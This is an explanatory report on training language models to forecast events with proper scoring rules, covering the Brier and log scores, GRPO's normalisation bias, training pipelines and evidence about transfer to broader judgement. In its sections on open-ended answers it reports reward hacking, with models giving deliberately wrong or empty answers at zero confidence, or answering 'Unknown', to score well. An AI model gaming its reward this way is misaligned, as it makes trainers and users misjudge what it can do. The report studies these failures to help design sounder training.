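# Training AI on prediction accuracy: does optimising one metric produce broader good judgement?

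## What is the proposal, and what would count as good judgement?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by training on a great deal of text. Developers can train such a model to forecast by asking it how likely an event is, finding out what happened, and adjusting the model so that it puts more probability on true outcomes. Some people who favour this practice think a model that gets better at predicting events will also get better at weighing evidence, giving advice and helping people decide. Others expect little improvement beyond the model's forecasting score.

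A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave an AI forecasting system this question: "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" In one of five runs, the system answered 28%. A question "resolves" when people learn the answer, and this one resolved as No because the website did not make the change in time. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so this forecast scored (0.28 − 0)² = 0.078. It would have scored 0.52 if the website had made the change in time. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and an answer of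 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The run started at 50% and dropped to 5% after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when it found the president's order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and stayed there through several fruitless searches. Then it found that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which take years to update, and settled on 28%. If it had stopped after the first search, its 5% would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, about thirty times better than the score it got after learning the facts that mattered. So a single outcome is very weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one takes outcomes from many questions.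 A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such a score to train a model. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the better-rewarded answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces 31 wrong solutions and one right one to a hard problem. The update strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to the right one. For forecasting, trainers often use the Brier score with its sign flipped, so that higher is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Thinking Machines'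 *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 article on work by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model got more reward the more probability it put on what happened.

A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking an answer against a known result. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, and in programming the trainer can run the code on test cases. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. For example, no program can look up whether a reply about a quarrel with a colleague was wise. For these requests, developers commonly use a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences between answers to score new ones.

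Forecasting falls between the two. Levy places it in "a gray zone of verifiability", since the answer does not exist when the model makes its prediction but will exist later. Trainers can use questions that have already resolved, as long as they resolved after the model's training text ends and no information about the answer reaches the model (leakage). The check is also noisy. The right probability of rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6, yet every time a six comes up, an answer of 100% scores higher than the right one. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that standard RL updates can push a model into extreme overconfidence or gibberish under these conditions, and they had to modify the method.

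RL of this sort is a form of hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system in whatever direction raises one measured score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a prompt that explains to the model how its stated probability affects its score, then adds "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE." The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that trainers use in place of the thing they care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target.

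Prediction accuracy can easily improve without any improvement in judgement. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 71% resolved No. A forecaster who knew only this and answered 29% to every question would get an average Brier score of about 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but would have no insight into any particular event. This habit would be useless to someone asking for advice, whereas the habit of checking how a website makes its maps might be useful in many situations. The dispute over forecasting training is largely about which kind of habit it teaches, and therefore about transfer, which is improvement that the training causes on tasks outside the training set.

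### The case for training on forecasts, and the case against

Supporters see a gap in current training. Language models first learn by imitating human text, which covers nearly every subject but takes them only to about human level. Reinforcement learning (RL) takes them further, but mostly on short, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. Levy doubts that even superhuman skill at mathematics and coding clearly leads to general ability. A superhuman programmer might mainly produce more software, while a superhuman forecaster would let people see the likely results of their choices before making them.

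Judgement is hard to train directly because most of it can't be checked against a correct answer. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* observes that it is hard to push a system to excellent levels without some way to assess quality, and that the basic fallback is human opinion. But training on approval teaches a model to please. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, a 2026 post about AI advisers, compares the adviser people need with a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not strictly the patient's preferences. A model that learns from approval can easily succeed by repeating the current expert consensus or giving the answer the user will like. Neither strategy helps it forecast whether a ceasefire will hold, because an agreeable answer doesn't affect the outcome. The proposal relies on events to provide a signal of what is true that does not depend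 on anyone's opinion of the answer.

Supporters also think that this training signal can cover many kinds of question. A model can forecast how a patient's illness will progress, whether a clinical trial will succeed, or whether a change to a program will break it. Forecasting can even extend to advice. Trainers could reward a model for predicting what experts will conclude some years from now, or whether a user who follows a suggestion will later be glad of it, if the user reports back. Supporters answer the concern about noise by saying that ordinary language-model training already copes with it. A model learning to predict the next word is sometimes penalised for an excellent prediction because the writer made a typing error, but such accidents average out over many updates. Some supporters add that a system which only returns probabilities is less dangerous than one that acts.

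Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, also favour training on a very large scale. Bosse and colleagues use the boldest wording, calling forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". Their claim is about measurement, but the proposal is about training, and a test that is an excellent guide to ability in other models can be a poor one in models trained on it.

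The opposing expectation is that a model learns only what raises its score. It may learn how often questions resolve No, the habits of question writers, or a general caution about extreme probabilities, which improve the score but don't help anyone choose a career. Rewarding the model on a single outcome can also teach it to rationalise outcomes, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. And people want much of their help with judgement in areas where feedback is scarce. The writer Wei Dai, commenting on the post about AI advisers, notes that AI becomes superhuman where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback and lags in areas like philosophy and long-horizon strategy. Forecasting training might only improve AI in one more field where feedback is plentiful.

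I would not treat these as positions that argument alone can settle.

### The parts of good judgement

In this report, good judgement means the ability to reach sound conclusions and make sound choices when evidence is incomplete, including when there is no known correct answer to check against. The careers charity 80,000 Hours defines it more narrowly in *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *"Good judgement" and its components*, emphasises decisions and names two ingredients, which are understanding of the world and heuristics, the mostly unspoken rules of thumb people use to choose.

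People who take forecasting seriously disagree about how much of good judgement it covers. One estimate is perhaps 1%, with the rest including abilities such as setting a direction, knowing whom to trust and deciding how much effort a problem deserves. The counterargument is that good forecasters also need many of the abilities on such a list, like research skills or allowing for their own biases. It is more useful to separate forming an accurate picture of the world from choosing well based on it. Forecasting exercises the first ability but leaves gaps even there, since a person could have the best Brier score in the world on questions that matter to nobody.

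A forecasting reward acts directly on calibration. It can improve how a model finds evidence only if the model does its own searching during training. In Mantic's set-up, which Thinking Machines published, research agents gathered the material beforehand and the model in training worked from a fixed prompt, so the reward could not teach it to search better. This limitation matters because, in the map example, only one of Murphy's five runs identified the static images as the key uncertainty. Once that run had the fact, weighing it moved the forecast from 65% to 28%. A forecasting reward can also affect how a model weighs evidence, but only through the final number.

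Noticing which questions matter is a separate skill from predicting accurately. The people who build the training set choose the questions, and 80,000 Hours says that forecasting does not cover choosing them, though it still expects people who improve at forecasting to improve in general judgement. A doctor may estimate very accurately whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure but never think to ask whether the patient is pregnant.

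Comparing options requires a forecast for each of them, including the ones that nobody ends up taking, and those forecasts never resolve.

Good judgement also involves balancing values. Cotton-Barratt imagines a company deciding whether to publish a snappy advert that contains a minor inaccuracy. The company has to weigh the rule against lying, its wish for a good advert, a gut prediction, a spreadsheet, and advice from a partner and a marketer. With a perfect sales forecast, it would know how much the advert would earn but would still have to decide how much a small untruth matters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, accepts this division between forecasting and weighing values. Its author would like to ask an AI "should I marry this person?" and get back an estimate of the chance of divorce within five years, rather than a yes or no.

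### Five grades of transfer

Since "better judgement" can mean any of these things, evidence for it needs sorting by how far it lies from the training task. Five grades, from near to far, will do:

1. New questions of the same kind. After training on yes-or-no questions about politics and business, the model does better on later yes-or-no questions about politics and business.
2. New subjects, formats and time spans. The gain carries over from elections to clinical trials, from yes-or-no answers to quantities, or from next month to the next decade.
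3. Calibration on questions that are not about the future. When the model is 80% sure of a historical date or a diagnosis, it is right about 80% of the time.
4. Accuracy on other checkable tasks. The model gets more answers right in mathematics, science or programming, which is more than being honest about how many it gets wrong.
5. Quality of open-ended advice and choices. People who consult the model end up with better plans and decisions, including on matters where no answer key exists.

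Success at one grade does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a model could become well calibrated on historical dates by lowering its confidence in every answer, without learning any more history. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* therefore recommends comparing forecasting training with an external calibrator, a separate correction to the model's stated probabilities, using the same data, model and computing budget. If the correction does equally well, the training has probably improved how the model reports its confidence without changing its reasoning much.

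Even generalising from one kind of forecasting to another is not trivial. Astral Codex Ten notes that tests of top forecasters concentrate on simple questions, such as who will win the next election, and that there is less data about long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Predicting events several decades away is a large step from predicting events a month away.

Good advice is the grade that people care about most, and it is also the hardest to test. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) warns of a future in which people can use AI's full capabilities for goals that are easy to measure but not for goals that are hard to measure, such as good advice. An evaluator can ask people to rate the advice, but such ratings are the same signal that teaches models to please. Or the evaluator can follow what happens to the people who took the advice, but this is slow,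 and one person's result is as little evidence about the advice as one unchanged map is about a 28% forecast.

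## What does a scoring rule reward, and what does it ignore?

Forecasting training computes a reward from two numbers, the model's stated probability and the outcome. Anything the model learns from the training must come from that reward.

Suppose an event has a true probability q and the model reports p. With probability q the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

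q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The q(1 − q) part comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no report can reduce it. The (p − q)² part is the squared difference between the reported probability and the true one, and it is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 each receive an average penalty of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

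If a trainer used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of squaring it, the expected penalty at q = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4p. The penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 70% and only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so the model would learn to claim certainty even when it was unsure.

The "true probability" here means the best probability anyone could give with the forecaster's information. A badly informed forecaster can still be honest. The calculation also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event.

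Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper scoring rule strictly proper if no other report does as well on average as the honest one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. When q = 0.7, an honest report averages −0.61 and a report of 0.9 averages −0.76. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, write that researchers in the 1970s developed such rules for meteorology, economics and psychology, long before anyone used them to train language models.

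Besides honesty, these rules reward the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Imagine 100 days, with rain on 30 of them. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 10% on 50 of the days, 5 of which are rainy, and 50% on the other 50, 25 of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second gets 0.17 (lower is better), because the second can partly tell wet days from dry ones. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) describe the standard result behind this example, which is that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a "refinement" part. The refinement part measures how well the forecasts sort events into likely and unlikely ones.

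A model can therefore raise its score by finding and using better information, or by reporting what it already knows more accurately. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *ALPHABET* for a model that does its own searching. The model's shortfall from a perfect forecaster is the sum of an information gap, due to evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to a forecast that doesn't fit the evidence it did find. Maximising the reward shrinks the sum, but isn't mathematically guaranteed to shrink both gaps. This is a serious weakness in the theory behind the hope that forecasting training improves judgement, because a model that closes only the reporting gap has learned little about the world.

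### What has no effect on the score

The reasoning behind a forecast has no direct effect on its reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning before each forecast, but computed the reward only from the final probability and the outcome. If a careful argument and a muddled one both lead to a forecast of 20%, the reward is the same. Training selects against muddled reasoning to the extent that it produces worse forecasts over many questions, but this effect is weak on yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* points out that a model with wrong reasoning still has about a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly, so training often reinforces incorrect reasoning.

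The importance of the question doesn't affect the score either. One example question from Turtel and colleagues' study is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by a certain date. Another is whether a joint statement from an India–Russia summit will announce a new payment system in rupees and roubles. An error of 20 percentage points lowers the score by the same amount on both. Trainers could multiply the reward on important questions by ten, and honest reporting would still be the best strategy, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change which report maximises it. But someone would have to decide which questions are important, because the score doesn't measure that.

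The Brier score also penalises a forecast very little for ignoring a small probability of disaster. If the true probability q is 0.01, forecasting 0 instead of 0.01 adds only (0.01)² = 0.0001 to the expected score. On about 99 out of 100 such questions, the disaster doesn't happen, and a forecast of 0 scores slightly better than a forecast of 1%.

Suppose officials must decide whether to evacuate a valley below a damaged dam. An evacuation costs $1 million, and a dam failure without one would cost $1 billion. If the chance of failure is 1%, staying put has an expected cost of $10 million, so they should evacuate. If the forecast is 0 instead, they stay, and the error costs them $9 million on average. That error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Forecasting 60% when the probability is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much, but it wouldn't change the decision about the dam because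 officials should evacuate at either probability.

Foster and Hart explain that every decision under uncertainty generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the loss is the harm from whichever choice looked best given the forecast. The officials should evacuate whenever the probability of failure is above 0.1%, so the rule for their decision gives forecasts of 0.2% and 90% the same score, since both lead to an evacuation, but gives forecasts of 0.2% and 0 very different scores. The Brier score is, up to a constant factor, the equally weighted average of such rules over decisions with every threshold between 0 and 100%, so decisions with thresholds below 1%, like the officials', get only 1% of the weight.

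Foster and Hart prove that a well-calibrated forecaster stays well calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. Somebody who acts on calibrated forecasts also has no regret, meaning they could not have done better by systematically treating every "30%" as some other number. So calibration is useful whatever the decision, which favours forecasting training. Refinement doesn't carry over between scoring rules in the same way. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper rule. A better Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts for a particular person's decision.

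The logarithmic score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. Reporting 0.1% for a 1% event lowers the expected log score by 0.014, about 70% as much as reporting 60% for a 50% event. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the first error is less than a hundredth of the penalty for the second. But if a model gives an event a probability of 0 and the event happens, the log score is minus infinity, which a trainer can't use. Turtel and colleagues therefore treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million got the same reward.

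Ye and colleagues show that a cut-off can even make the rule improper. They consider a log score that never falls below the logarithm of 0.001. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 2,000. If the disaster happens, the forecaster gets the same minimum score for saying "0" as for saying "1 in 2,000". If it doesn't happen, "0" gets a slightly better score. So the forecaster's best strategy is to say that the disaster is impossible.

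### Five proper rules as rewards for one model

Every strictly proper rule has the same best answer, but in August 2026 Turtel and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies human forecasters, tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b separately with each of five rules, keeping everything else the same. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news stories for training and 965 others for testing. Each question came with summaries of earlier news articles and resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and training ran for 200 updates.

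Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability placed on the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. The beta rules average over decision thresholds, as described above, but weight them unequally. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds. Beta(8,8) puts most weight near 50%, and gives a threshold of 10% less than a thousandth of the weight it gives a threshold of 50%.

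The table below shows how the models did on the test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies when the forecasts are sorted into ten bins. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved No, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last three columns divide the improvement in the Brier score between bias, information and noise, as percentages of the untrained model's score. Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low on average, information is how much they vary with what happens, and noise is how much they vary for unrelated reasons. These three figures are estimates from a statistical model, and a negative figure means that the forecasts got worse in that respect.

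| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
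| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved Yes, would score 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, and its calibration error hardly moved. This makes sense because most of these events were unlikely, and the rule gives almost no reward for distinguishing 5% from 10%. The model trained on Beta(8,8) still did worst despite writing by far the longest answers, about seven times as long as those of the model trained on the spherical score.

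I would read little into the order of the top models, because the main comparison trained only one model per rule. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the rankings were equally good. Brier training still added more information, while log training did more to reduce bias and noise. A user who can average many forecasts might prefer the better-informed Brier-trained model, since averaging removes noise, while someone who has to act on a single forecast might prefer the steadier log-trained one.

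It matters more for the question of broader judgement that, in all five models, reduced bias accounts for more than half of the estimated net improvement. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, in a test where fewer than three in ten questions resolved Yes. Their ability to tell which events would happen improved much less, from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. Simply lowering the untrained model's probabilities might have achieved a good part of that net improvement without any training. But the models worked from fixed news summaries, as in Mantic's set-up, so they couldn't learn to search better.

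### How the training algorithm can change the target

The derivation at the start shows what a forecaster should report to get the best expected score. In training, however, an algorithm adjusts the model after each batch of answers, without the model calculating expected scores. These adjustments can favour a different report from the one the scoring rule favours.

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The difference is the answer's "advantage", and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This is convenient in mathematics or programming because it puts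 easy and hard problems on the same scale.

In forecasting, the division causes a problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model's four answers are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. With the Brier score as the reward, the advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | Average over outcomes | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
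| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the honest answer of 70% is reinforced most on average. Dividing them shifts this to 80%, because the rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.146, against 0.079 when it does). The division therefore shrinks the updates from a No more than those from a Yes.

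Ye and colleagues derive the general result. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the group's scores when k happens. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the training target from q(k) to q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the standard deviation is 0.1 for Yes and 0.3 for No. Then q(k)/σ(k) is 0.7/0.1 = 7 for Yes and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for No. The new target for Yes is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875, so the algorithm trains the model to say 87.5%. The target stays correct only if the standard deviations are equal. The proof holds the evidence fixed and assumes large groups. It describes the direction of a single update, because the standard deviations change as the model does.

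Dividing by the spread can make the model overconfident. If the answers in a group lie close together around some probability p, the Brier score makes a Yes pull the forecast up with a strength proportional to 1 − p, and a No pull it down with a strength proportional to p. When 70% of such events happen, the two pulls balance at p = 0.7. Dividing by the spread makes every pull equally strong, so 70 upward pulls outweigh 30 downward ones whatever the current forecast is, and the forecasts drift towards 100%.

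Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered the problem for yes-or-no outcomes. They trained models to predict chance events with a log-likelihood reward. GRPO made the models highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. They traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

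They then tested it by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight Chinese model, with and without the division. With the division, forecasts got steadily worse on both the Brier and log scores, whichever score was the reward, because the model became too confident. The answer it rated most likely was still right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only the percentage of correct answers would have missed the decline.

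The fix is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this keeps the update pointing in the right direction on average. Turtel and colleagues left out the division in their comparison of the five rules. They also dropped a common penalty for moving too far from the original model, because training would then have had to balance forecast quality against similarity to that model. Leaving out the division also helps if a trainer wants important questions to count for more. Multiplying all of a question's rewards by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the division would cancel almost all of the extra weight.

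### When the model also chooses its answer

A yes-or-no question specifies the event, and the model only gives a probability. Many questions are open-ended, like one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* about who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. These require the model to give both an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The model can then easily get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and assigning it a confidence of 0.

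In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further with only the Brier score of its stated confidence as the reward. The model soon began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and calibration error were perfect.

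Their remedy adds one point for a correct answer. If the model's answer has a chance c of being right and the model honestly reports c, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c), which equals c². This rises with c, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. They prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can give a similar guarantee if the bonus for correct answers is large enough.

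Adding a one-point bonus for correct answers to the logarithmic score can still reward a model for being wrong on purpose, because the score is unbounded. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports c as its confidence, the expected reward is c + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c). For an answer with a 34% chance of being right, that is about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. The model does better by being wrong on purpose unless it has an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being right.

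Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to test this. A random process repeatedly picks one of five options, with fixed but hidden probabilities. The model sees up to five past picks and must predict the next one, but it can also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. After training with the Brier version of the reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and nearly perfectly calibrated. After training with the log version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0. The log version didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They designed the game to keep the model unsure, and they think the danger depends on the data and the size of the model. Questions about the future can easily leave a model equally unsure.

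A reward with the right optimum can still lead a model to avoid answering. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compared three rewards for open-ended forecasting questions. Rewarding only correct answers produced badly calibrated models, whose confidence scores were worse than if they had reported 0 every time. The second reward, which the paper calls the Brier score, is mathematically the same as Damani and colleagues' combination of correctness and Brier score. The model trained on it answered "Unknown", with a confidence near 0, in about 40% of samples.

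Answering "Unknown" did almost as well under this reward as the best policy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1² = 0.01, and "Unknown" gets 0. The difference is so small that training does little to push the model towards better guesses on hard questions. The researchers' third reward added a full point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. Stating the honest 10% confidence still earned the most, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and the model got more answers right without doing worse on the Brier measure. For yes-or-no questions, where the model can't choose an easier event to predict, the researchers kept using only the Brier score.

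## How are language models trained to forecast, and how good are they now?

The rewards for open-ended answers are part of a larger training pipeline. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes how a group in Tübingen, Germany, used it to train OpenForecaster8B. The group has released its questions, code and model. OpenForecaster8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many competing models are far larger.

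### From news articles to a forecaster

The group started with about 248,000 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025, three-quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. For each article, a language model wrote three questions that someone could have asked before the news came out, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. It gave each question some background, a rule for resolving it and a short answer from the article. This produced about 745,000 questions.

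A second language model rejected 60% of the questions, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then kept only the best question from each article, which left about 157,000. More than 40% of these contained their own answer, so the model rewrote them and a program deleted any that still revealed it. Removing questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024 left 52,183. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 that the group had filtered only for revealed answers. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse.

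Nearly 45% of the answers are people's names and another 20% are places. The model gets no practice at predicting quantities.

The group trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model that already reasons in writing before it answers. A retrieval program searched a million news articles and added up to five relevant passages to the prompt, using only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and another model checked them against the correct answer. The group also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete at forecasting. The final run went through the data five times and took about 1,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Making the training and test questions cost about $3,000.

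The group tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. It wrote them using five news outlets that had supplied no training questions, and didn't look at the results until the end. The paper's Brier score for open-ended answers runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores being better. On this score OpenForecaster8B beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. It also answered more questions correctly than the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, though slightly fewer than the other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of any model tested.

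The articles raised every model's accuracy by 9% to 18%, and the benefit levelled off after about five passages. As in Mantic's set-up, a fixed program chose the articles, so the model couldn't learn to search better.

The improvement also depended on the form of the question. In a side experiment, the group trained one copy of the model on 20,000 open-ended questions and another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions. On new open-ended questions, the first copy's score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 and its accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%, while the second copy's score rose only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The skill barely carried over between the two formats, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that forecasting training teaches general judgement. However, the two sets of questions came from different sources, so their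 subjects may explain part of the failure. Training on a mixture of both kinds worked best overall.

The group also tested the model on yes-or-no questions with outcomes due as late as 2028. Most have no outcome yet, so the test measures whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. The paper's main text reports that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but its detailed results show overall reductions of only 15% and 4%. The model improved most on questions joined by "and". It got worse at negation. If it gives an event a 70% chance of happening, it should give a 30% chance of it not happening, but on one measure its violations of this rule were 46% larger after training.

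### Better evidence or better probabilities?

Earlier in 2025, Turtel and colleagues also trained a model on prepared evidence. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, picked a random date before each one closed, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw the questions in the order the events happened, and saw each one only once because repeated passes caused severe overfitting.

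On 1,265 later questions, the average forecast from seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Since the headlines were fixed, the gain had to come from better use of them, better-adjusted probabilities, or averaging the seven runs. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39, which suggests that its forecasts contained information that the market prices did not reflect.

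Relying on prepared evidence seems to limit how much this training can improve a model. A developer who had written an Oxford thesis on forecasting training found that small models improved until they matched large ones and then stopped, at a level that depended on the length of the prepared summaries. In 2026 the developer built an imitation of the internet as it stood on a past date, with everything later hidden. The model could search old versions of Wikipedia and a news archive, open web pages through the Wayback Machine, and look up Google search trends and financial data.

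The developer used these tools to train DeepSeek V3.1, a large open-weight model, for several thousand dollars. After spending about $5,000, the developer found that a model limited to three tool calls per question during training could make good use of ten during testing. Training with fewer calls saved a lot of money, because training costs grow with the square of the length of a run. On 100 randomly chosen questions from Metaculus's Spring 2026 contest, the trained model got a better Brier score than much larger commercial models.

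A test of only 100 questions gives an imprecise score. Turtel and Franklin's score had a margin of error of about ±0.0125 on 1,265 questions, and with the same spread of results, the margin on 100 questions would be about ±0.045. Comparing models on identical questions reduces the uncertainty, but the developer had scored many versions of the model on those questions, which makes a lucky result more likely. Even so, the model didn't beat the best existing AI systems.

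Training the model to predict prices on busy prediction markets quickly improved its performance on the questions those markets cover, but the improvement generalised poorly to other questions. The developer suspects the model learned to look for other people's forecasts online, which doesn't work for events that few people have written about.

A system that trains on questions about the future doesn't need an imitation internet, because nobody knows the answers yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 new yes-or-no questions each evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. The models had to search the web at least once before forecasting. The next evening, a program looked up the outcomes, dropped the roughly 36% of questions whose answers it couldn't yet find, and used the rest to update the models. After eight days,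 three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on.

These are encouraging signs of transfer to new formats, but nearly all the questions resolved within a day or so. The models could also look up betting odds, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how much of the improvement came from finding them.

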